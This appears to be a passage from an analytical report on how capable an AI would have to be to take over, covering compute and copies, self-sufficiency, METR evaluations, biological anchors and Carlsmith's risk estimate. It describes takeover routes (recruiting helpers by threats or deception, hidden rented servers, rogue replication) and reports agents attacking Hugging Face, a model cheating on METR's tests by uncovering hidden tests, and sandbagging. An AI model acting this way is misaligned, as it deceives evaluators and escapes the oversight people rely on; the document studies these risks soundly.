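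The example of 1.6 million copies probably isn't typical. By the same formula, it implies about 830 trillion training tokens, far more than Epoch AI's central estimate of 300 trillion for all usable public text. A developer could use that much compute only by repeating text, generating more of it, or doing a lot of later training, such as practice on problems whose answers can be checked. Running a model can also use chips less efficiently than training it, because memory speed often limits how fast a model produces tokens.

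Some of Karnofsky's readers questioned whether a developer could afford the copies. A company that rented its hardware and spent 99% of its budget on training could run only about 16,000 copies in the example, not 1.6 million. Karnofsky answered that investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay at least as much again once it had worked. Another reader pointed out that an AI might need a large share of its training compute all the time if it had to keep learning. That would apply to the kind of system Byrnes expects, since he thinks open-ended progress requires constantly changing the weights.

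One copy also isn't equivalent to one person. At 50 tokens a second, a copy writes about 37 words a second, nearly 20 times as fast as a quick typist. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, so a million of them may be much less useful than a million different experts.

AI agents would also have to work together. According to a later investigation by METR, many OpenAI agents coordinated an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. This is evidence that AI agents can coordinate, but the attack was far from a takeover.

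### Whether an AI would need its own civilisation

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if an AI could take over with a million copies, it would soon have a million copies. They argue this in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, a page on their book's website. Some people object that taking over the world requires a civilisation, because no individual, however clever, can replace the farms, mines, factories and millions of workers that an army depends on. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a company can copy a trained AI as soon as it has one, whereas a new adult takes decades to raise. They estimate that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any time in August 2025, the population of a small nation.

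This deals with the workers but not with the farms and factories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to use the ones people have already built. It could run on our computers and take control of our machines, then use them to build better ones. This is the stronger part of their answer, because an AI that took over existing factories wouldn't have to develop industry from scratch.

They also argue that humans built all this from nothing, so a superintelligence could do the same from a much better starting point. This comparison is less helpful because humans had thousands of years and nobody was trying to stop them.

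An AI that used human infrastructure would still have to keep it working. Writing in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra proposed a milestone she calls self-sufficient AI, a population of AIs, with all their machines, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. At first the AIs might make more copies by writing more efficient code, but eventually they would need robots to mine quartz, make chips and build power plants. They would also have to survive rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

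An AI would need to be self-sufficient before it killed everyone, or it would soon fail too. But Cotra thinks it could plausibly take over sooner and keep control while people did some of the physical work. It might even become self-sufficient by tricking or forcing people into building what it needed.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about how far away AI self-sufficiency is. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who argued that dispersed knowledge would prevent a takeover, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

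Lee's main reason is that robots take longer to spread than people expect. He once wrote that small delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere, and six years later they still weren't. Human hands are very good at applying just enough force, and human bodies can work for decades. A robot whose elbow motor fails every week isn't worth buying. Cotra thinks software limits today's humanoid robots more than their bodies do. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. RAND similarly warns in a paper on robotics that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

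Knowledge is another obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra expects companies to train AIs on much of this work because automating it would be profitable. She also expects later systems to get better at working out unfamiliar jobs from textbooks and practice.

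An AI that still relied on people might not need many experts. Cotra suggested that about a thousand unskilled people might be enough if they wore cameras and earpieces and the AI told them what to do. Lee agreed that an AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone. But he thought it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because the work is spread all over the world and some of it, such as the last 1% of a job at a mine in Chile, would need a person on site.

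If Lee is right, people would keep some power after losing control of their governments and armies, because they could refuse to work. How much this would protect them depends on whether they could organise while an AI was watching and threatening them. Lee hopes people wouldn't put up with this treatment, but the AI would only need enough workers in the right places to cooperate.

### Why the surroundings matter

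RAND's and Cotra's requirements each include something outside the AI, such as control of factories or robots in use. An AI that already helps run power grids and military drones therefore has less left to do to take over than an identical copy that doesn't.

Greenblatt, who doubted Byrnes's forecast of a sudden breakthrough, has tried to define takeover-capable AI with this in mind. An early version of his definition asked whether the AI would have more than a 25% chance of taking over if nobody else had powerful AI. A commenter objected that existing models might already qualify. A company or country that was sure to have no rivals in AI could build much stronger systems, so it might well have a 25% chance of taking over the world eventually. Its power would come mostly from the absence of rivals, with very little due to the model it started with.

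The commenter suggested that a model would meet the definition if either of two events made an AI-assisted takeover at least twice as likely: someone stealing the model today, or developers taking another six months to learn which models were too dangerous to use. Greenblatt had considered similar definitions and found them even harder to reason about.

Greenblatt preferred to call an AI takeover-capable when plausible interventions on known human institutions, made within a few months, would no longer be enough to prevent a plausible takeover. An AI running secretly on OpenAI's computers isn't takeover-capable if the government could still defeat it by forcing OpenAI to improve its security. His definition also includes cases where a group of people uses the AI to seize power, which this report doesn't count as takeover. A commenter asked what plausible intervention could stop China if no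 other country could build powerful AI, and Greenblatt replied that delaying a takeover would count as preventing it.

Greenblatt's definition is useful because it identifies when a warning would come too late. But the threshold depends on how fast institutions act, so a government could raise it by preparing, without any change to the AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about an insurgency of AI-controlled robots. The participants thought it was crucial to prepare before the crisis. They prioritized fast analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure, and a detailed response plan.

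An AI with human helpers might need fewer abilities of its own. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could recruit people with threats, deception or honest offers of better treatment later. These helpers could rent servers and buy property in their own names, which would make the AI's hardware hard for the authorities to find.

Other AIs could raise or lower the level of capability an AI would need to take over. One hostile AI has little chance against a thousand equally capable AIs that are willing to protect people, but if those AIs join it, their numbers help it instead. One of Karnofsky's readers suggested that even a small difference in aims might end the cooperation between powerful AIs. Karnofsky replied that there was no clear answer, but that AIs could well share many aims if developers trained them in very similar ways. Both outcomes seem possible, and we couldn't predict which would happen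 from the number of weights an AI has or the number of tokens it was trained on.

### Flawed and specialised systems

titotal, who showed how little an AI could learn from three frames of a falling apple, has also argued that almost no AGI would be able to conquer the world. All people and all complex programs have flaws. Training tends to remove the ones that affect the task an AI is trained for and leave the rest. Bobby Fischer, for example, believed absurd conspiracy theories, but they never hurt his chess. Since developers don't train AI to conquer the planet, titotal expects it to be especially unreliable at that.

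One reader replied that developers will train AI in most of the necessary skills anyway. Companies want systems that can plan, persuade, break into computers to test their defences, control machinery and run large organisations. This seems right to me about the individual skills, but combining them against opponents who are trying to shut the system down is a different task. Training for ordinary business would provide little practice at it.

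titotal's second argument is that specialists beat generalists. The winner of an Olympic triathlon would lose a relay race to a team made up of the world's best swimmer, cyclist and runner. Similarly, titotal expects the best AI to be a collection of specialised programs with a manager, which needn't be very clever and which people could replace if it rebelled.

In the comments, another reader argued that specialisation would keep any single AI from becoming good enough at everything to defeat all other people and AIs. The first reader answered that GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 at nearly everything, so a general model might outperform every human specialist. An AI also doesn't have to be the best chess player to use a chess program. A team of specialists could have all the abilities on the list between them, so specialisation makes takeover harder mainly if people notice what the AI managing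 the team is doing in time to replace it.

titotal also thinks weak AIs would give us warnings. An AI that expected a stronger rival to replace it might attack too early and lose, after which governments would watch more closely and developers would spend more on safety. Another commenter objected that people would go on building stronger AIs anyway. titotal accepts this, but thinks defences could improve faster than the AIs do. This is plausible if the early attempts are obvious and alarming. If an AI only copies itself to a few rented servers and waits, there may be no warning.

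### How METR judges how close a model is

In a November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR looked for two abilities that it expects an AI would need for most routes to takeover. One is speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other is "rogue replication", in which an AI gets the resources it needs to run independently of people and prevents those resources from being shut down. If a model can do neither, METR considers the overall risk of takeover low, although it admits that an AI might also contribute to takeover by sabotaging work inside an AI company.

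METR estimates both from a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. It gave the model 170 tasks, mostly in software, and found out how long people take on each. It then fitted a curve of roughly this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which makes b about 0.8. On a task that takes a person 20 hours, the curve gives a success rate of about 16%. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself takes.

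METR projected this trend six months ahead. Its high-end estimate for OpenAI's models was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and it thought most reasonable methods would give less than 20 hours. It considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for either of the two dangerous abilities.

METR's reasons had more to do with reliability than with the length of the tasks. An AI can't make a researcher's coding ten times faster if checking its code takes more than a tenth of the time that writing it would have taken. Rogue replication would mean avoiding the police and fraud investigators, who are much less predictable than a software test. METR had also seen agents solve programming problems that take people an hour but make disastrous mistakes when organising a simple party.

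A few months later, METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. But according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR found that the agents couldn't take over directly, because they lacked the judgement and reliability to withstand a serious investigation.

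### Three values for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, and found that it cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these cheating attempts.

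| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting the cheating runs as failures probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes most of the evidence about several long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. METR didn't consider any of the three values reliable. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting the cheating as success had raised the horizon only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

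Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest value put GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals and couldn't fully automate AI research. METR thinks limited ability does more than good intentions to prevent current models from causing a catastrophic loss of control.

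The cheating is worrying for takeover in a way that a time horizon doesn't capture. When a system gets around its test environment, it fails the programming task as METR defines it, even though it has managed something closer to hacking.

METR also depended on OpenAI for access and information. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

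### What developers have found

AI companies also set their own thresholds. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of danger it tracks. In July 2026, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classed the models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below High in AI self-improvement. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity.

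This doesn't mean that Astra could take over. Hacking is one of the eight abilities on TakeOverBench's list, and a model could be extremely good at it without being able to run a chip factory or keep human allies. But hacking would help with several of the others, because a skilled hacker can steal money, secrets and computing power. OpenAI's findings could also be biased in either direction, since a company may want to avoid the precautions that come with a high rating, or it may like the publicity.

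### Why a failed test can mislead

A model can fail a test it is capable of passing if evaluators don't give it suitable instructions, tools and enough time. Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of over two and a half hours in METR's scaffold, but less than an hour with the same weights in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold. METR couldn't rule out that another scaffold would do better still.

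The tests can also be faulty. METR found seven tasks that were unclear or required tools the model didn't have. Excluding those tasks raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. A higher token limit made less difference. METR allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt but saw only modest gains after the first 5 million.

A model's success on a test is usually stronger evidence than a failure, provided the model didn't cheat, because it shows that at least one way of using the model works. A failure shows only that the methods the evaluators tried didn't work, and someone who steals the model could spend months finding a better method.

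A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To help rule this out, METR asked OpenAI whether it had suppressed any of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's abilities or trained the model to hide its reasoning. OpenAI said it hadn't, and METR accepted this without checking independently. METR found no sign of sandbagging in the model's written reasoning but described its evidence as weak.

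## How a capability requirement becomes a probability of catastrophe

Tests like METR's give some idea of whether an AI could take over. The risk also depends on whether it would try and whether people would stop it. The chance of a takeover by a given date is

P(takeover) = P(capable) × P(tries | capable) × P(succeeds | capable and tries)

where the vertical bar means "given". The first factor is the chance that at least one system passes the capability threshold by that date. The second is the chance that such a system seeks control, and the third is the chance that it then gets it.

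The first and third factors depend on where we set the threshold for "capable". If it means almost certain to win, the first factor is small but the third is close to 1. A lower threshold raises the first factor and reduces the third. So someone who sets a very demanding requirement to show that capable systems are far off can't also assume that people would probably stop one.

A need for vast amounts of data would mainly affect the first factor, lowering it only until somebody has the data or a substitute, such as a more efficient way of learning or practice on problems with checkable answers. It is little evidence about whether a capable system would seek control. It could even raise the third factor, since a developer able to train on more data can also run more copies.

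### Two people with the same best guess

Suppose Alice and Bob both estimate that a takeover would require 1,000 times as much training data as present systems have, or an equivalent. Neither is sure, so each uses a bell curve for the exponent in powers of ten, centred on 3 because 1,000 is 10³. Alice's standard deviation is 1, so she is about 68% confident that the true multiple is between 100 and 10,000. Bob's is 3, so his 68% range runs from 1 to a million.

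The chance that systems meet the requirement after a given advance is

P(capable) = Φ((a − 3) / s)

where a is the advance in powers of ten, s is the standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. With no advance, this is Φ(−3), or 0.13%, for Alice and Φ(−1), or 16%, for Bob. The table also multiplies each result by 10% for the other two factors combined, a figure chosen only for illustration.

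| Advance over present systems | Alice: requirement met | Bob: requirement met | Alice: takeover | Bob: takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13% | 16% | 0.013% | 1.6% |
| 10 times | 2.3% | 25% | 0.23% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 times | 50% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 10,000 times | 84% | 63% | 8.4% | 6.3% |

Bob's estimate of the present risk is more than 100 times Alice's, although they have the same best guess of the capability required. Bob is less sure of that guess, which raises his estimate while systems are far below it. Once systems have passed it, his uncertainty lowers his estimate, because he still thinks the real requirement could be much higher.

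An advance could come from using data more efficiently. If the fivefold saving in data that Kim and colleagues estimated held at this scale, it would raise Alice's chance from 0.13% to 1.1% and Bob's from 16% to 22%.

### Whether the spread is justified

Bob's 16% comes almost entirely from his choice of standard deviation, and he may have chosen 3 only because the subject feels uncertain. His curve also implies a 2.3% chance that a thousandth of today's data would have been enough. If he finds that absurd, he should cut off some of the low end of the curve, which will lower his 16%. Alice is 99.87% confident that present systems fall short, and she would need very good evidence about those systems to be that sure.

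It's tempting to settle the matter by pointing out that no AI has taken over. If c is the chance that present systems are capable, and q is the chance that capable systems would have tried and succeeded by now, Bayes' rule gives

P(capable | no takeover) = c(1 − q) / (1 − cq)

With c at 16% and q at 10%, Bob's estimate falls only to 14.5%. If q were 90%, it would fall to 1.9%. The absence of a takeover is therefore good evidence only for someone who thinks a capable system would very probably have acted already. Tests of what present systems can do are more useful because they don't depend on whether a system has tried to take over.

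### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known attempt to estimate something like the first factor. Cotra wrote it while at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. It estimates when developers could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning software that would speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year. An AI might transform the economy without being able to take over, or the other way round.

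She first asked how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. For most of her estimates she used

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does per second of experience. H is Cotra's "effective horizon length", which Epoch AI describes as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the system made it better or worse. The remaining factor, K × P^α, is the number of stretches of experience of length H the model needs, and it grows with the parameter count, P. Cotra put α at about 0.8.

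The formula multiplies computation per second by seconds of training data, so her compute estimate is largely an estimate of data. H was her greatest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, a range of about 100 million to one.

She then looked to biology for reference points, or anchors.

| Anchor | Basis | Typical requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
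| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A model somewhat larger than a brain, with seconds or minutes per data point | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, with a year or more per data point | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same larger model, with hours or days per data point | between the short and long figures | 30% |
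| Neural network, long horizon | The same larger model, with months or years per data point | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | | more than all of them | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is closest to the view that a capable learner needs little data. A brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, does 10²⁴ operations. Cotra raised this figure by a factor of 1,000, partly because the models of 2020 learned less efficiently than people. GPT-3 was trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro has since taken nearly ten times the unadjusted figure, and the model hasn't transformed the economy, so Cotra was right to raise the figure for methods like today's. That doesn't rule out Byrnes's forecast, which depends on a method nobody has found.

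The genome anchor takes its parameter count from the roughly 750 MB of information in human DNA. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design anything so compact, since each parameter would have to take part in millions of times more computation than in an ordinary network. She also tested the anchor against mice, which have about as much DNA as people. If genome size determined the cost of training, researchers could have trained a mouse-sized model to pick up new video games quickly for about $2.25 million, but nobody had done so by 2020. She still gave the anchor 10% weight, mainly as a way to estimate how much of an ordinary network's training would need long stretches of experience.

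Cotra did justify part of her spread with evidence, as Bob would have to. She gave no weight to requirements below 10²³ FLOP, about what DeepMind had used for its StarCraft system, and reduced the weight on requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷. She argued that if so little computation had been enough, some company would have made a fortune from it. These adjustments removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability. She relied on judgement for other choices. She called the factor of 1,000 somewhat arbitrary, and she gave the lifetime and evolution estimates standard deviations of about five powers of ten, wider than Bob's.

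Finally, she combined these requirements with forecasts of falling chip prices, rising spending and better algorithms. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares her results under three sets of assumptions.

| Result | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of transformative AI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median year | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

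Karnofsky accepted most of the criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful. He argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that it sets rough limits on the date but can't identify the year. Using it to set limits is reasonable, but people often quoted the median, which now looks inaccurate.

### What went wrong with the dates

In February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in a post titled *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He thinks Cotra was right about much of what mattered. She correctly expected AI to improve mainly because developers used more computing power, and she came close on how fast spending would rise. But he no longer finds her median of about 2050 plausible, and he attributes most of the error to one input.

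That input was algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra relied mostly on a 2020 study of image recognition. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She expected slower progress towards transformative AI because researchers couldn't measure that progress directly. Alexander puts her figure at about 1.3 times a year and the real rate at about 3 times. He explains that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little left to gain, while methods at the frontier were improving much faster. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

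Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. Alexander describes the required growth as about twelve powers of ten, which would take about 22 years at the expected rate and about 12 at the actual one. When the forecaster John Crox put measured growth rates into a later version of the model, which also allows for AI speeding up its own development, the resulting date was 2030.

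Alexander found that the high and low anchors roughly cancelled out, so keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result.

If effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, a requirement 1,000 times higher is met only about three years later. If it grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, the delay is between five and six years. A large requirement therefore protects people for long only if growth slows or if something that money can't buy, such as a particular kind of data, runs out first.

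Critics of Alexander's account think he is too generous to the method. When someone multiplies five rough guesses, each typically off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by a factor of about five. One critic estimated the number of car dealerships in the United States this way and was off by about a factor of ten. The error could be far larger if one guess had no connection with the truth. The critics object to the evolution anchor, which Cotra based largely on the brains of tiny worms called nematodes, because they see no reason why the amount of computation in nematodes should affect how hard it is to build an AI. They argue that if a method can produce an estimate like that, its more sensible-looking estimates are suspect too.

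They also think the method did change, as Yudkowsky had predicted when he criticized the forecast in 2021. Around 2024, developers began to get large gains by letting models reason for longer before answering. Alexander doesn't think this change was big enough to count. Another participant in the argument agreed with him, arguing that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person and so can't replace growth in training for long.

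I think Alexander is right about the arithmetic, since removing the worms hardly changes the median. But the critics are right that two bad guesses cancelling out is no evidence that the middle one is good. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely. This is probably because Cotra entered algorithmic progress and falling compute prices as single values instead of ranges, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out. Like Alice, she was too sure about part of the calculation, though she allowed enormous uncertainty about the anchors. Hobbhahn's own version gave a median of 2036.

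Some newer forecasts no longer rely on biology. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures, uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated programmer would need. This bases the requirement on something measurable, though METR's three values for GPT-5.6 Sol show how unreliable the measurements have become. Cotra has also continued to underestimate progress. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she wrote that her January software forecasts already felt much too conservative.

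### Whether the answer came first

A more serious charge is that forecasters adjust models like this until the answer looks respectable. On this view, if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have changed some other input to keep the date near 2050. Forecasters can do this without being dishonest, by rechecking their inputs only when a result is shocking.

Yudkowsky made a broader version of the charge in December 2025. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he wrote that Open Philanthropy and allied researchers in Oxford had used invalid reasoning to reach bad estimates of timelines and risk, and that these estimates controlled funding and crowded out views he considered saner.

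Several people disagreed. One replied in the same discussion that Open Philanthropy's other reports had given both longer and shorter timelines. This commenter also said the estimates had little effect on grants for technical research, because funders preferred to prepare for early and dangerous AI, where they thought they could do more good. Another commenter compared Cotra with superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests. In 2020 she predicted training runs costing a billion dollars by 2025. According to the commenter, superforecasters in 2022 expected the largest runs to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050. If nearly everyone underestimated AI, special pressure at one foundation isn't needed to explain why Cotra did too.

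Yudkowsky's own record can also be challenged. In 2017 he bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, which could prove as wrong in the other direction. He answers that he was mostly telling Cotra that nobody knew the date, and that he called her timelines too long only because people pressed him to name a direction.

Alexander found the charge less convincing after looking into it, because Cotra had hardly any other research on algorithmic progress to choose from. But she did choose to assume slower progress than the image study had found, and to keep the evolution anchor at full size although she knew of ways to do better than evolution. Both choices lengthened her timelines. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040, largely from thinking it over and talking to people rather than from simply raising the rate of algorithmic progress. So a reasonable version of the model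 could have given an earlier date from the start. This doesn't prove that she was under pressure, since ordinary caution would have led to the same choices.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Cotra's model covers only capability, while *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) covers all three factors. Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, considers systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. He breaks the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

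| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems, at an affordable cost | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Making them safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some of them seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
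| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product of these probabilities is about 5%. The first five premises correspond to takeover, and their product is 5.4%. Of those five, the first two correspond to P(capable) and give 52%, the next two give a 26% probability of trying, and the fifth gives a 40% probability of success.

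If we became certain that such systems will be affordable by 2070, the first premise in Carlsmith's estimate would rise to 100% and the chance of takeover would rise from 5.4% to 8.3%. If we thought they needed so much data that there was only a 1% chance of affording them, the chance of takeover would fall to 0.08%. So beliefs about data requirements could move the estimate anywhere from nearly zero to 8.3%, the limit set by the other premises. This assumes that the other probabilities stay the same, which they might not if cheap systems were also harder to control.

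Carlsmith warned readers not to rely on the exact number. His estimate varied with his mood between 1% and 10%, and when he entered low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%.

### Whether many steps make the answer too low

Yudkowsky calls the main objection to this method the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any step a probability as high as 99%, so each added step tends to lower the product. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and twenty give 12%. People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true. If unsafe AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, for example, humanity might be in much worse trouble than it seems today. The conclusion could also be true even if one of the steps is false, since somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity,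 without a strong incentive.

The choice of steps is also partly subjective. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) covers much the same argument but lists a separate precondition, that some AI systems know they are AIs and can tell whether they are in training or in use. A forecaster who multiplied by a probability for this precondition would get a lower estimate without any new evidence.

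Carlsmith agrees that these biases exist and that his figure is a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe by 2070. He would add a percentage point or two for cases that don't fit all the premises. But he replies that estimating a single overall probability, or using very few steps, can hide how many things have to go wrong, which could make the answer too high. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He got the same result when he estimated the chance that things go well at each step.

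These checks are weaker than they look, because he already knew his original answer and, as he says, had got used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Testing small changes to the probabilities may be more useful. Raising each of the six by ten percentage points (and capping the last at 100%) gives about 13%, while lowering each by ten points gives 1.6%. Hardly anyone can tell a 40% chance from a 50% chance on questions like these, so we can't use the method to tell whether the risk is 2% or 13%.

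Some people who suspect Cotra of aiming for an acceptable date also suspect that Carlsmith's 5% was a socially safe number. Cotra and Carlsmith both later changed their estimates in the direction opinion was moving, but they did so before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and public opinion changed most. Carlsmith also describes a pressure in the other direction, because he mostly discusses the subject with friends and colleagues who are far more worried about AI than most people.

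### What experts and forecasters estimate

People often quote probabilities of AI catastrophe side by side even though they refer to different events. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and AI experts debated and estimated various risks. In January 2026, Cotra gave her own figures for that year.

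| Who | Event | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey (median) | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | no date | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey (median) | The same outcome, because people can't control advanced AI | no date | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament (median) | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 12% |
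| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament (median) | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament (median) | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament (median) | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | over 10% |
| Cotra, 2026 | Unrecoverable loss of control | end of 2026 | 0.5% |

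Only some of these events resemble takeover. The tournament's extinction question leaves out any takeover that people survive, so its figures should be lower than estimates for takeover. The question about 10% of humanity includes disasters in which a person uses AI as a weapon but no AI takes control. The survey questions on disempowerment are closer to takeover, but the first could also include a group of people using AI to take power from everyone else.

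The two survey results can't both be right if they describe the same group's beliefs. Losing control of AI is one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different researchers answered the two questions, and mentioning loss of control probably made that outcome easier to imagine. A wording effect that doubles the median is a good reason to treat the survey as a measure of how worried researchers are and to put little trust in the exact percentage.

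The superforecasters' low figures deserve some weight because of their record on other questions, but they badly underestimated the cost of training. Someone who expects the largest training run of 2050 to cost $300 million will naturally assign a low value to P(capable). Their estimates might have been much higher if they had known how fast spending would grow. The tournament's AI experts have a different weakness, which is that people who already worry about AI may be more likely to specialise in its risks.

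Cotra's 0.5% is smaller than the other estimates, but it covers only a single year. For the same year, she gave a 5% chance that an AI would outperform the best human experts across the board. If loss of control requires such an AI, her figures imply a 10% chance for the other two factors together, the same as in Alice and Bob's example. If less capable systems could also escape control, the implied chance is lower.

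In late 2022 Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. The superforecasters' estimates fall well below that range, as does the median researcher's answer to one version of the survey question. None of the surveys asked people to estimate the three factors separately, so we can't tell whether those with low estimates think capable systems are far away or expect them to be safe when they arrive.
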